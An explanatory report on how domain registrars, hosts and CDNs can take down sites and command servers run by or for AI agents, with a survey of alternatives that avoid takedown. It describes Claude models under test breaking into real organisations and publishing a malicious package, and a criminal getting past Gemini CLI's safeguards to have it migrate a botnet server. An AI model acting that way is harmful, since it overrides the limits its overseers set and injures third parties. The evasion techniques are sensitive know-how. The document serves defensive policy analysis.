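# Domain registrars, hosting providers and content delivery networks as takedown points for AI agents

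## What do registrars, hosts and content delivery networks each control?

Domain registrars, hosting providers and content delivery networks are companies that make websites and other online services reachable. A registrar sells the domain name that people type or click. A hosting provider, or host, rents out the server on which the site runs. A content delivery network (CDN) relays traffic between that server and its visitors, and often hides the server's address. Scam sites depend on these companies as much as legitimate sites do, and so do command servers, from which infected computers fetch their instructions. Police, banks and security firms therefore ask the companies to stop serving these sites and servers. A takedown is any act by an intermediary or authority that makes a site or server unreachable.

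The customer behind a site may be an AI agent, which is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as running commands or buying services. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that directs it or answers for it, though in principle an agent can lose its operator and keep running. A takedown works the same way whether the customer is a person or an agent; a suspended domain name, for example, no longer leads to the site.

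### From the link to the page

Suppose an operator wants to steal bank passwords. The operator, or an agent on the operator's instructions, registers a .com name that resembles a bank's, rents a server, puts a copy of the bank's login page on it, signs up with a CDN and texts the link to thousands of phones.

When someone taps the link, the phone first needs the site's IP address, the number that networks use to deliver traffic. It queries a resolver, a lookup service that the phone company or internet provider usually runs. The resolver queries the registry, which runs the top-level domain, in this case .com. The registry publishes a zone file, which lists the active names under .com and the name servers for each. The fake bank's name servers belong to the CDN, and they return one of the CDN's own addresses. The phone connects to a CDN machine, which sends a saved copy of the page or fetches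 it from the origin server, the rented machine that holds the site. That machine sits in the host's data centre, and the host's network connects to the rest of the internet through an upstream provider.

Registrars sell domain names to the public under contract with a registry, which sets terms and prices and maintains the zone file, according to *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of how phishers choose where to buy names. The fake bank's registrar took the order and entered the name with the registry. Visitors' traffic doesn't pass through the registrar's systems, but the registrar can change the entry on which every visit depends.

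Browsers, mail filters and internet providers can also block the link for their own users. The *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021) treats this as a separate remedy from takedown. The report is by SSAC, the security committee of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system (DNS). Blocking can be quick, but the site stays online, and people whose software or provider doesn't block the link can still reach it.

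### The name

Of all the parties in the naming system, the registrar knows the most about the buyer. It has the buyer's account, contact details and usually a payment record, though a fraudster may have given false details and used a stolen card. The registry usually has no contract with the buyer, but it sees the names sold by every registrar under its domain ending, so it can notice patterns that no single registrar could.

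The usual action against a domain name is to suspend it. The registrar sets the status code clientHold, telling the registry not to activate the name in the DNS, according to ICANN's *EPP Status Codes*. The "client" is the registrar, as the registry's customer, and Afnic, the registry for .fr, warns readers not to confuse it with the domain holder. A registry can also suspend a name on its own authority by setting serverHold, which takes precedence over any status the registrar sets.

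Once the fake bank's domain name is on hold, the link in the text messages stops working after a short delay, when resolvers' cached answers expire. Email at the domain stops too. The page itself is still on the server, and the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *DNS Technical Abuse* (2020) points out that a suspended site remains reachable through its IP address. This is little use to a phisher, since few people will type a bank password into a page whose address is a string of numbers. It is more useful to someone running a command server, because malware can have the IP address written into its code.

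So the operator still has the server, the page, the CDN account and any passwords already collected. The operator can bring the page back by buying another domain name and connecting it to the same server. The bigger loss is probably the messages already sent, because their links no longer work and the operator has to send a new batch.

Registrars and registries can also take other actions on a domain name. *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021), a guide from the gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group, which represents registries of generic endings such as .com, sets out the options much as the Policy Network does.

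| Act | What changes | What happens to the fake bank |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Nobody can transfer, delete or edit the registration | The site keeps working while investigators look at it |
| Redirection | The registry or registrar swaps in other name servers | Visitors reach a police notice or a monitoring server |
| Transfer | Another party takes control of the name | The operator loses the name, and the new holder decides where it leads |
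| Deletion | The registration ends | The link dies, but anyone can later buy the name, the operator included |

Redirecting a domain to a monitoring server is called sinkholing. The server logs the devices that connect to it, which helps investigators find victims. Sinkholing suits botnets (collections of infected computers under remote control) because the infected machines keep contacting the domain. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network writes that redirection does not stop ongoing abuse, but that seems too strong for a fake bank site, since people who follow the link no longer reach the login page.

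Suspending a domain name usually achieves more than deleting it. After a registrar requests deletion, the name ordinarily enters a 30-day redemption period, during which the registrar can still restore it. Five days after that period ends, anyone can register the name again. If the name is suspended instead, no one else can register it for as long as the current registration lasts. The gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group therefore considers suspension almost always the better choice.

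ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains registrars' contractual duty to act on evidence of phishing and a few other technical abuses. It includes a case much like the fake bank, in which a registrar receives a report about a link to what looks like a large bank's login screen. The registrar finds that the name has no other public website, the customer is new and the registration is five days old. It sets clientHold, and it may add a transfer lock so that the buyer cannot move the name to another registrar and start again. These facts all concern the use of the name and the age of the account, so the registrar does not have to find out whether a person or an agent placed the order.

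### The CDN

A CDN sees the visitors' traffic, and it knows the origin server's address because it has to fetch pages from there. It may know very little about its customer, especially one with a free account, which leaves no payment to trace. Prince and Starzak, two executives of Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, write in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that more than 20 percent of the web uses the company's services and that most of its customers pay nothing.

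In the example, the CDN also runs the name servers, so the link fails when the CDN withdraws its service. The operator can restore the link by logging in at the registrar and entering other name servers, which can point to a rival CDN or straight to the origin server. The link in the old text messages then works again, because the name, the server and the page are all still in place. Without a CDN, though, anyone who looks up the name gets the origin server's address, can work out which host it belongs to, and can complain there.

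A CDN can cause much of that exposure without withdrawing anything. Cloudflare explains in *Our approach to abuse* that it cannot remove content it does not host. It forwards complaints to the website's operator and to the host, along with the origin address so that the host can find the page. For some kinds of complaint, the reporter can ask Cloudflare not to notify the operator. That seems wise for a fake bank, since the complaint would mainly warn the operator to move the site. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of abusive domains and networks, objects to Cloudflare's approach to sites that Cloudflare does not host.

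One company can fill several of these roles. Cloudflare also sells domain names and hosts whole sites on products such as Cloudflare Pages. If the operator had put the login page there, Cloudflare would be the host and could remove it.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks links and files against many security scanners, and that at least five scanners flagged. They judged that 1.36 million of these belonged to attackers, and 587,784 of those, about 43 percent, had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a CDN. Mashood and Nabeel interpret this as an effort to mask the origin. That is plausible, but much of the ordinary web uses the same free service, so the count alone doesn't show whether attackers chose it to hide or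 for convenience. The data also suggest why blocking a CDN by IP address is a poor substitute for takedown. Two addresses each served more than 230,000 of the attack domains, and blocking such addresses would also affect the legitimate customers who share them.

### The server and the network behind it

Only the host has the page itself. According to the gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group, content leaves the internet only when someone deletes it from the computer that hosts it or takes that computer offline permanently. The host has the customer's account and payment details, and it can see how much traffic the server handles and where the traffic goes. Its access to what is on the server depends on the product. On shared hosting, it manages the software and can open any file. On a rented virtual server, the customer may have the only password, but the host can still switch the machine off.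 The host does not control the domain name or copies of the site elsewhere.

If the host closes the account, the fake bank's site stops working, but its link stays active. The CDN might still show a saved copy of the login page, but without a server behind it, the form has nowhere to send the passwords. The operator still has the domain name, the CDN account and probably a copy of the files. To restore the site, the operator rents another server and changes one address in the CDN's settings. Someone who opens the link in yesterday's text message then reaches the new server without noticing the change. Closing the account therefore deletes the content but leaves the route to the victims intact, the opposite of suspending the domain.

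Police can go further and seize the machine, or obtain a copy of its disk from the host. A seized server looks the same to visitors as a closed account, but investigators may obtain the stolen passwords, records of the operator's logins and the addresses of other servers. The operator has to replace the machine and assume that investigators know everything on it. If the machine runs virtual servers for many customers, copying the disk disrupts the others less than seizing the machine.

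Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints. Complainants then have to turn to the host's upstream provider. The host's network announces its addresses under an autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies it to other networks, and the upstream provider can stop carrying its traffic. This is the least targeted measure, because it can cut off all the host's customers, including legitimate ones, unless the host has a second connection. The upstream provider's customer is the host, so it knows nothing about the fake bank's operator and cannot remove individual pages. Once disconnected, the host must find another upstream provider, and the operator can either wait for that or move to another host. Disconnecting a large commercial cloud over one phishing page would be disproportionate, because it has so many legitimate customers.

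Even if the registrar, the CDN and the host all act on the same afternoon, the operator keeps the site's files and any passwords the server has already passed on. The operator can then buy another domain, hosting and CDN service from the same companies under a new account, or from their competitors.

### Sites that belong to someone else

The fake bank's domain is maliciously registered, meaning that its operator bought the name to do harm. Many other phishing pages are on compromised domains, which are legitimate domains that an attacker broke into, often through a flaw in the website's software. Suspending a compromised domain is usually the wrong response.

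ICANN gives the example of a car-dealership franchise with a three-year-old domain name. The company's email runs on the domain, and each franchisee has a separate site on its own subdomain. A phishing page appears on one franchisee's site. The registrar cannot suspend a single page or subdomain, only the whole domain, which would also take down the company's email and every other franchisee's site. So it leaves the domain running, notifies the owner and sets a deadline for removing the phishing page.

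Suspending the domain would also leave the page on the server, where the attacker could still get in, and the page would reappear when the domain was restored. Someone with access to the server has to remove the page and fix the vulnerability. Nosyk and colleagues assign that job to the host or the site's webmaster, depending on which of them manages the server. Under SSAC's scheme, complaints about a compromised site go first to the owner and the host, and the registrar serves only as a source of contact details. Free website builders raise a similar difficulty, because a fake bank site on a builder's subdomain shares its registered domain with all the builder's other customers. Complaints about such a site should therefore go to the builder.

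Whether a name is malicious or compromised also affects who should act first. Under the main text of SSAC's report, the registrar should act first against an abusive name, and the registry should step in if the registrar declines or fails to respond. Seven committee members dissented, arguing that registries can and should suspend maliciously registered names themselves because this harms only the abusers, and that several registries already did so on a large scale without trouble.

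Their argument depends on telling compromised domains from those that attackers registered. Mashood and Nabeel counted a domain as compromised if it was at least three years old when it first appeared on VirusTotal or if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular sites. This rule classed 10.7 percent of their domains as compromised and 89.3 percent as registered by attackers. The SSAC dissenters, citing earlier research on phishing alone, put the attackers' share at about half. The two figures cover different kinds of abuse in different years, so they do not show a trend. The rule also errs in both directions, since it can count a bakery's site hacked a month after it opens as an attacker's, and a name that an operator buys and leaves idle for three years as a victim's. A registrar handling a complaint has better evidence than age, because it can check the account, the other names in it and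 the page itself.

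## Which agent activities need a public address, and what can replace one?

The fake bank depends on a registrar, a host and a CDN because strangers have to be able to reach it. An agent needs a public address, meaning a domain name or IP address at which others can start a connection, if a victim, an infected machine or a customer must be able to find it. An agent that starts every connection itself doesn't need one, so it can carry out harmful activities from a machine that nobody outside can reach, much as a laptop on home Wi-Fi can load web pages without being a website.

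Such a machine still reveals an IP address to every service it connects to. That address leads to a host or an internet provider, which can cut the machine off. But someone first has to notice the connection, record the address and complain. A phishing link is easier to report, because everyone who receives the message also receives the link's address.

### When others have to find the agent

A scam site, such as a fake shop or a copied login page, needs a public address because its victims have to open it, usually on an ordinary phone. The address has to keep working for as long as the messages and adverts that lead to it are circulating.

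Command servers also need a public address. The infected computer usually starts the connection, because home routers and company firewalls block most incoming traffic, so the malware has to contain the server's address or be able to work it out. The same is true when software helps to run the server, as with the botnet that an operator ran through an AI coding agent. Operators have many more ways to hide a command server than a scam site, because malware can use a meaningless address, a slow connection or special software that would put off a bank customer.

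Services that sell to the public, such as shops for stolen data or rented attack tools, fall somewhere between the two. Their customers will put up with some inconvenience, but new customers have to be able to find the service, and the police can usually find it the same way.

A single fraud can combine activities that need an address with others that don't. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) compares live phishing pages, scanned from April to August 2026, with ordinary websites. Excluding pages on free hosting, the domain had an MX record, which names the server that receives its email, in 29.7 percent of the phishing scans and 86.7 percent of the ordinary ones. Most of the phishing domains were apparently not set up to receive mail, so the messages that brought victims there may well have come from other accounts. This is only a hint, because a domain without an MX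 record can still send mail. Suspending such a domain stops the page but may leave the sender free to advertise the next one.

### When the agent makes the connections

An agent that breaks into a company's systems can connect to its victim without having a public address. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two examples in which Claude models under test broke into real organisations from test machines that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic later estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a host ample time to cut the connection. However, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected across all the incidents in the first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything, so a host that relies on complaints would have received none from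 them.

In the remaining incident, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. A registrar or host can do little to stop such a package from spreading, because victims download it from the library's own address. If the package sends stolen data back, whoever provides the destination can shut it down. Similarly, a program that an intruder leaves behind to await instructions needs a command server or some replacement for one, which its provider can shut down.

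Fraud by chat or phone also runs on other companies' systems. A romance scammer needs an account on a dating site or messaging app, or a phone number. The app holds the victim's replies until the scammer's program connects to collect them. The app company can close the account, and the phone company can disconnect the number. Domain takedown is relevant only if the scammer sends the victim to a website, such as a fake trading platform. If the victim simply transfers money, the bank is better placed to intervene.

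An agent that posts on social media has no domain of its own to suspend, so the platform is the main point of control. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine someone who directs an agent to publish two batches of 100,000 false posts about American politicians and make them appear to come from many different people. They argue that application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software use another company's service, limit what a misbehaving agent can do. That seems right for an agent that uses the platform's API, since the platform can restrict or revoke its access. An agent that operates an ordinary browser is harder to tell from a human user, and the platform has to recognise it by its behaviour.

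Running the model that drives an agent doesn't require a public address either. Many agents send each step of their work to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns the result. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They consider traffic to inference providers the most reliable current structural detection point, because a few cloud companies handle most of the advanced models' work. They rate monitoring this traffic as moderately feasible and warn that outsiders see less as agents move from the cloud to local hardware. An agent running a downloaded model on its own machine makes no calls to an inference provider. Their proposals haven't been tested on a real case of lost control, since nobody had confirmed one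 when they wrote.

### Free subdomains and tunnels

An operator can get a public address without buying a domain or renting a server. Many platforms let anyone publish a site at an address under the platform's own domain, such as Cloudflare's pages.dev. The platform provides the server and the certificate that browsers use to set up an encrypted connection.

Phishers use these platforms heavily. In the data that Çolhak and colleagues collected, 15,086 of 33,387 phishing scans, or 45 percent, were of pages on free hosts. The share was 47 percent for links from OpenPhish, a phishing-intelligence feed, but only 18 percent for links from a list that Türkiye's Cybersecurity Presidency maintains. OpenPhish supplied more than nine-tenths of the scans, so the overall figure mostly reflects what OpenPhish collects. The share of all phishing that uses free hosts could be noticeably higher or lower.

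Strutt and Piscitello (2026) give several reasons for its popularity in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, part of a series from the consultancy Interisle. Companies often trust links under a well-known platform's domain, including subdomains created by strangers. Some platforms also offer AI tools that can produce a near-copy of a brand's page with a working login form. This is evidence that people use AI to build pages, but not that agents run scams by themselves. Finally, many of the platforms serve developers, who upload all kinds of code, and the platforms' operators have trouble finding disguised malicious scripts quickly.

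Strutt and Piscitello also report that phishing on free and cheap hosting fell between their 2024 and 2025 studies, largely because there was less of it on Google's Blogspot. It grew again in the 2026 study, apparently because phishers used other providers' subdomains much more. This looks like displacement, although phishers may simply have found newer platforms more convenient.

A free subdomain gives its user less control than an owned domain. An operator who owns a domain can point it at a new server when a host closes the account. The platform controls both the name and the page of a free subdomain, so it can remove both at once, and links already sent to victims then stop working for good. The loss of reach is smaller, since the page still opens in any browser, but the link shows the platform's name and tends to be longer. The median phishing link in Çolhak and colleagues' data had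 43 characters on free hosts and 37 elsewhere.

Tunnelling services provide a public address for a machine that doesn't have one. Developers use them to show colleagues a website running on a laptop. A program on the laptop opens an outgoing connection to the tunnelling company and keeps it open. The company accepts visitors at a public address and passes their requests back along that connection. An agent could use the same method to run a public website from behind a firewall that blocks incoming traffic.

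Tunnels are convenient but unreliable. The site goes offline if the machine sleeps or loses its connection, and free plans often restrict traffic or change the address between sessions. Tunnels therefore suit a short scam better than a service that customers return to. The tunnelling company can close the tunnel immediately, and it sees the IP address the hidden machine connects from, which may help the police find the machine. But the company doesn't hold the site's files, and the operator can open a new tunnel with a competitor.

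### Compromised sites and home routers

An attacker can also take over someone else's machine. On a compromised website, the attacker adds a page or a script that redirects visitors, and benefits from the site's age and reputation.

Mashood and Nabeel largely based their count of compromised domains on domain age, which is weak evidence of how common compromise is. Among the phishing scans outside free hosting for which Çolhak and colleagues had a usable creation date, 21.0 percent involved a domain no more than a week old. The older domains include some that attackers broke into and others that they bought earlier or second-hand. A young domain is still a useful warning sign, since 91.5 percent of the ordinary sites had domains more than five years old, but age does little to show that a site on an older domain is safe.

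Compromised sites are unreliable for the attacker. The owner may delete the page at any time, and a routine software update may remove the attacker's access. Visitors can also recognize the fraud from the address, for example if a bank's login page is on a bakery's domain. The owner and the host usually have good reason to remove the page, but a neglected site may have nobody reading complaints.

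AI agents might make weak sites easier to find. In one of the two break-ins Anthropic describes, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. The model was looking for the answer to a test exercise and had no website to host, so the case shows only that an agent can carry out the search.

Criminals use hacked home routers mainly to hide where their traffic comes from. SocksEscort, a service that American and European authorities disrupted in March 2026, infected home and small-business routers and sold access to them. A bank that received a login attempt through one of these routers saw an ordinary household's IP address. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*, customers used the service to take over bank and cryptocurrency accounts and to file fraudulent unemployment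 claims. One victim in New York lost $1 million in cryptocurrency.

SocksEscort had offered about 369,000 IP addresses since the summer of 2020, but in February 2026 its application listed only about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Law Enforcement Dismantles SocksEscort Proxy Network in Operation Lightning* gives the larger total as more than 360,000 devices. The Justice Department's count of IP addresses is probably safer, because internet providers often change a household's address and one router can account for several. Even so, the gap between the two totals suggests high turnover. Owners replace or update their routers, so a service like this has to keep infecting new ones.

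SocksEscort hid its customers' addresses but needed a public address of its own to sell to them. The authorities seized 34 domains and 23 servers in seven countries, as Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* reports. They also froze about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency, and the infected routers no longer carry the service's traffic. Because the business depended on its domains and servers, the police could seize those instead of visiting thousands of homes.

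Hacked routers can also carry incoming traffic, passing visitors on to a hidden scam site. The Justice Department's account of SocksEscort covers only customers' outgoing traffic. Incoming traffic would be harder to manage because home connections drop out and change address, so the operator would have to keep updating the domain's records. A registrar could also still suspend the domain.

When the routers themselves are the problem, their owners can update or replace them, and internet providers can warn customers or disconnect them. Governments can sometimes intervene directly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes a technical operation against routers that a Russian military intelligence unit had compromised. The unit used them for DNS hijacking, tampering with lookups so that a genuine name leads to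 the wrong address. The operation covered only the American part of the network, so routers elsewhere would need action by their owners, internet providers or another country's authorities.

### Messaging platforms and peer-to-peer networks

A messaging platform can replace a command server. The operator posts instructions to an account or channel, and the infected machines connect to the platform to read them. The operator doesn't need a domain or a server with a public address, and the traffic blends in with legitimate users' traffic. Shops for stolen data can use the same platforms to advertise and take orders.

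But the platform can close the account, which cuts off every infected machine that relies on it unless the malware has a fallback. Platforms may also limit how many messages an account can send. If the malware contains the account's access key, analysts can find the key by taking the malware apart. A company can block the whole platform to protect its own computers, but only if its staff can do without it.

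Peer-to-peer networks have no central server to shut down. Each infected machine stores the addresses of some others and passes instructions to them, so removing one machine makes little difference. But instructions arrive more slowly, the software is more complicated, and many machines can't accept connections because they sit behind home routers. A newly infected machine also needs at least one working address to join the network.

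Those features let investigators join the network with a machine of their own, collect the addresses of other members and report them to internet providers. If the software doesn't properly check who sent an instruction, investigators may also be able to disrupt the network, although they would generally need legal authority to change anything on other people's computers. No registrar or host can stop the whole network alone, so the work falls to police, security researchers and many internet providers.

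Some peer-to-peer systems also store web pages. Çolhak and colleagues list such decentralised hosting among the techniques frequently used in modern phishing. Most people can open these pages only through a gateway, an ordinary website that fetches them from the network. If the gateway's operator blocks a harmful page, the effect for a phishing victim is much the same as removal, even though copies remain elsewhere.

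### Onion services and blockchain addresses

An onion service is a site or server that people reach through Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides its users' IP addresses. The visitor and the service each connect to Tor and meet at a relay inside it, so neither learns where the other is. The service only makes outgoing connections. Its address is a long string of characters derived from a cryptographic key, and no registrar issues it or can suspend it.

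An onion service reaches fewer people because visitors normally need special software, pages load more slowly, and hardly anyone could recognise or remember the address. It is therefore a poor place for a fake bank, but it can work for a criminal market or a command server. The service still runs on a physical machine, which the host can switch off or the police can seize if investigators identify it, for example through a set-up error or a payment record. The operator can bring the same address back on another machine, provided that a copy of the key survives and nobody else has obtained it.

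A malware operator can publish the current address of a command server on a blockchain, where the malware looks it up. A blockchain is a public ledger copied across many computers, so no single company can delete an entry. The server is still hosted elsewhere, but if the host closes it, the operator can rent another and record the new address. Infected machines then find the new server without any change to the malware.

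Each new server is still vulnerable to takedown. The ledger is public, so once investigators know which entry to watch, they learn the new address at the same moment as the infected machines and can complain to the new host, though this helps less if the operator has chosen a host that ignores complaints. Writing to the ledger also usually costs a fee and leaves a permanent record. Many programs read blockchains through companies that run access points, and those companies can refuse requests for a known malicious entry. The operator may be able to switch to another access point, however.

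Some services also sell names that are recorded on a blockchain instead of in the ordinary domain name system. Most browsers can't open them without an extension or a gateway, so, like onion services, they are poorly suited to deceiving the general public.

Criminals' use of these channels is harder to measure than their use of free subdomains. Feeds of phishing links list pages that people can open in a browser, but miss most of what passes through private chats, peer-to-peer networks and onion services. They may also record a tunnel's public address without showing that the machine behind it is a laptop.

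An AI agent could plausibly reduce the labour of maintaining several of these channels at once, but it can't remove the inconvenience for the people they are meant to reach. A scammer who needs to reach thousands of bank customers will therefore still want a link that opens on the customers' phones. Command servers don't need such an audience, so easier technical work would probably help their operators more.

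| Activity | Need for a public address | Remaining takedown point |
|---|---|---|
| Scam site | Yes, and it must open in an ordinary browser | Registrar, registry, host or CDN; the platform for a free subdomain or tunnel; the owner and host for a compromised site |
| Command server | Yes, but a messaging account, peer-to-peer network or onion service can replace a domain | Registrar and host; the messaging platform; police and internet providers for a peer-to-peer network |
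| Service sold to the public | Yes, though customers may accept special software | Registrar and host; police seizure of domains, servers and funds |
| Intrusion | No, except to receive stolen data or keep control afterwards | Host or internet provider behind the outgoing connection; provider of any receiving server or account |
| Malicious software package | No, because the package library distributes it | Package library; provider of any address that receives stolen data |
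| Fraud in chats or by phone | No, unless it leads to a website | Messaging platform, phone company or bank |
| Posting on social media | No | Social media platform |
| Running a model | No | Inference provider or host; internet provider or police if the hardware is the operator's own |

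## How far can AI agents already set up and run sites and servers?

An agent that needs a public address must get a domain name and a server, install the site's software and keep paying the bills. By mid-2026, AI agents could do nearly all of the technical work, and some companies had begun to let them make the purchases too. In the best-documented cases, a person gave the instructions and owned the accounts. There is much less evidence of agents renting servers with money they have earned, and much of it comes from people promoting the idea.

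### Buying a domain and hosting on a user's account

Coding agents could build a website well before they could easily put one online. To publish a site, an agent needs an account with a host, a means of payment and an API token (a secret code that lets software give the host instructions). Customers used to set these up by filling in forms and copying the token by hand. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol, designed with the payments company Stripe, that lets an agent get all three.

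The user logs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells the agent what to build. The agent then requests a catalogue of services, such as hosting and domain registration, and picks the ones it needs, a step Cloudflare calls discovery. The next step is authorisation, in which Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address doesn't already have a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one; otherwise, the user has to approve the agent's access. For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never sees the card number. In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent starts with no account and finishes with a working application on a newly bought domain.

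The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service and may have to add a payment method, but the process requires no other human step. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Cloudflare presents this limit as protection for users against an agent that buys dozens of domains at their expense. The limit protects the public less well, because the user can raise it and a .com name costs roughly $10 a year, so even the default budget would pay for the domains of several fake bank websites.

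A fake bank set up this way would at least be linked to a logged-in Stripe user, though the login or the card could be stolen. But any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol. How much Cloudflare knows about its customer then depends on how carefully that platform checks identities.

Agents can also search for domains, check their prices and register them directly through Cloudflare's registrar API. Before the first purchase, Cloudflare requires the account to have contact details for the domain holder and an accepted registration agreement. Purchases are non-refundable. Cloudflare instructs agents in its documentation to ask the user's permission before buying, but relies on the agent's designer to make sure they do. This is a reasonable way to prevent accidental purchases, but it does little about fraud because a fraudster can design an agent that buys without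 asking.

### An hour online without signing up

On 19 June 2026, Cloudflare began letting agents publish sites for short periods without signing up for an account. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent working in the background gets stuck if it has to click through a sign-up page, and may then publish the site with another company. So when an agent without a login tries to publish, Cloudflare's command-line program now prints a message about an option to use a temporary account. If the agent reruns the command with that option, it gets a live site and a link that a person can use to claim the account.

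If nobody claims the account within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes it and everything in it. Until then, the agent can check the live page and publish corrected versions as often as needed. To keep the site online, a person has to claim the account by signing in to Cloudflare or registering.

Cloudflare's temporary accounts can remove the human step that remained in the Stripe protocol. According to *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, continuing with the temporary command counts as accepting the terms of service, and an agent can run that command by itself. Other platforms can create temporary accounts for their users through an API, but Cloudflare tells them to get each user's acceptance first.

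A temporary site can't have its own domain, so it gets an address under Cloudflare's workers.dev. It can hold up to 1,000 files of 5 MiB each and a database of up to 100 MB. These limits would rule out a large service, but a copied login page would fit easily.

Cloudflare limits how quickly anyone can create these accounts and may reject requests that fail further abuse checks. It also requires proof of work, which means the requester's computer must apply a mathematical function over and over. Each result is the next input, so splitting the job among several processors doesn't speed it up. The example in Cloudflare's documentation requires 16 million repetitions, which an ordinary computer can probably finish in less than a minute. Creating thousands of accounts therefore takes much more computing time, but someone who wants only one is hardly delayed, and the check doesn't identify the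 requester.

The one-hour limit probably does more to restrain phishing. An agent can request another temporary account when the first expires, but the page's address includes the account's name, so the new page would normally have a new address and links already sent to victims would stop working. An hour might still be enough to catch people who respond to a text message straight away. Cloudflare can also remove the page sooner if it learns of the fraud.

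InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* credits the design with a clear handover to a human owner. It also quotes Ronald Simons, a company founder, who asks how anyone will establish lasting ownership and accountability for what agents put online. The handover works if someone claims the site, but if no one does, Cloudflare may have little more than the IP address the request came from.

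AI website builders offer a similar shortcut without a coding agent, because they write and publish a site from the user's description. The copied login pages that Strutt and Piscitello described would supply most of what the fake bank needs, though the fraudster would still have to choose the bank, send the messages and use the stolen passwords. The builder receives the instructions before the page exists, so it could refuse to imitate a bank, whereas an ordinary host usually receives only the finished files.

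### A command server in six minutes

*Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by the security company TrendAI in July 2026, gives a much fuller record of a criminal using an agent to run infrastructure. It draws on more than 200 session logs, covering 19 March to 21 April, from a Russian-speaking man who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He controlled eight infected computers at a dental clinic and had access to the clinic's database. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the agent turned them into commands.

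Firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the connections to his existing command server, so he decided to move to a new one. On 23 March he had the agent summarise the old arrangement in a two-page guide. He then started a new session and told the agent to study the migration. TrendAI gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The operator gives the instruction |
| 12:48 | The new command server is running |
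| 14:20 | The operator returns from a break, and the agent reports that no infected computers have connected |
| 15:12 | The agent finds that Cloudflare is dividing traffic between the old and new servers, and tells the operator to shut down the old one |
| 15:22 | The operator shuts it down, and the agent confirms that all the infected computers have reconnected |

The six minutes in TrendAI's title cover only the time it took to get the new server running. The operator didn't have all his infected computers back until two hours and 40 minutes after he gave the instruction. TrendAI puts the debugging after the move at ten minutes, but that matches only the last step in its timeline. The operator had returned from a break 62 minutes before the computers reconnected. The agent apparently didn't fix the problem while he was away, and he eventually had to shut down the old server.

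He was also replacing a server that still worked, at a time of his choosing and with a guide ready. After a takedown, an operator might have to start without warning. But an old server that was already offline couldn't have received some of the traffic, so this fault might not have occurred.

Cloudflare sent traffic to both servers, which suggests that the operator kept the same domain and Cloudflare service. If so, the agent replaced only the origin server, behind a domain that the infected computers could already find. TrendAI writes that the agent installed the software on a new rented server, but doesn't describe it renting the server or buying a domain. The case is good evidence that a prepared operator can quickly replace a server after a host closes one, but much weaker evidence that the operator can recover when the registrar and the CDN also act.

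According to TrendAI, everything the agent needed fitted into three text files totalling about 5 KB, or four printed pages. They contained general instructions for the agent, a manual for the botnet and a six-step recipe for restoring it on another server. TrendAI expects criminals to share such files on forums, where people without technical skills could use them. The man in the logs, however, had already been running a command server, and TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could write the code within a day, so the agent may have saved him only a day's work. A beginner would gain far more if the files worked as well for them, but the logs contain no example of a beginner trying.

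TrendAI calculates that the agent wrote 89 percent of the text in the logs and the man 11 percent. It also says the agent wrote twelve times as many words as the man, but 89 to 11 is closer to eight to one, so these figures are best treated as rough. The amount of text is also a poor guide to who was in charge, since a short order can produce pages of code. TrendAI counts 59 unprompted suggestions by the agent during the migration session, but the man chose the targets, decided to move the server and gave the orders.

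The agent didn't always do what he wanted. Another attempted break-in failed after the session grew so long that the model lost track of the task. The model also refused to build a program that would spread itself to as many computers as possible, although he had got past its safeguards for other work. When he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. Google, which ran the model, could therefore interrupt parts of the operation that no registrar or host would have seen.

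TrendAI sells security products and advertises them at the end of the article, but this is no reason to doubt the timestamps, which include delays that weaken the article's headline. Its forecast that the method will spread needs more caution because it is based on one operator with eight infected computers.

### Servers for agents with a wallet

The man in TrendAI's logs supplied the agent with what it needed. Conway, a project that the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen launched in February 2026, is meant to let agents buy servers and domains for themselves. Its two main parts are Automaton, a free program that connects an AI model to a cryptocurrency wallet and a set of tools, and Conway Cloud, which sells the servers and model use that an Automaton agent needs.

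Conway Cloud takes payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. According to Christopher (2026) in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, buyers need no account, identity check or human registration, but no one has yet verified whether the service can deliver at meaningful scale.

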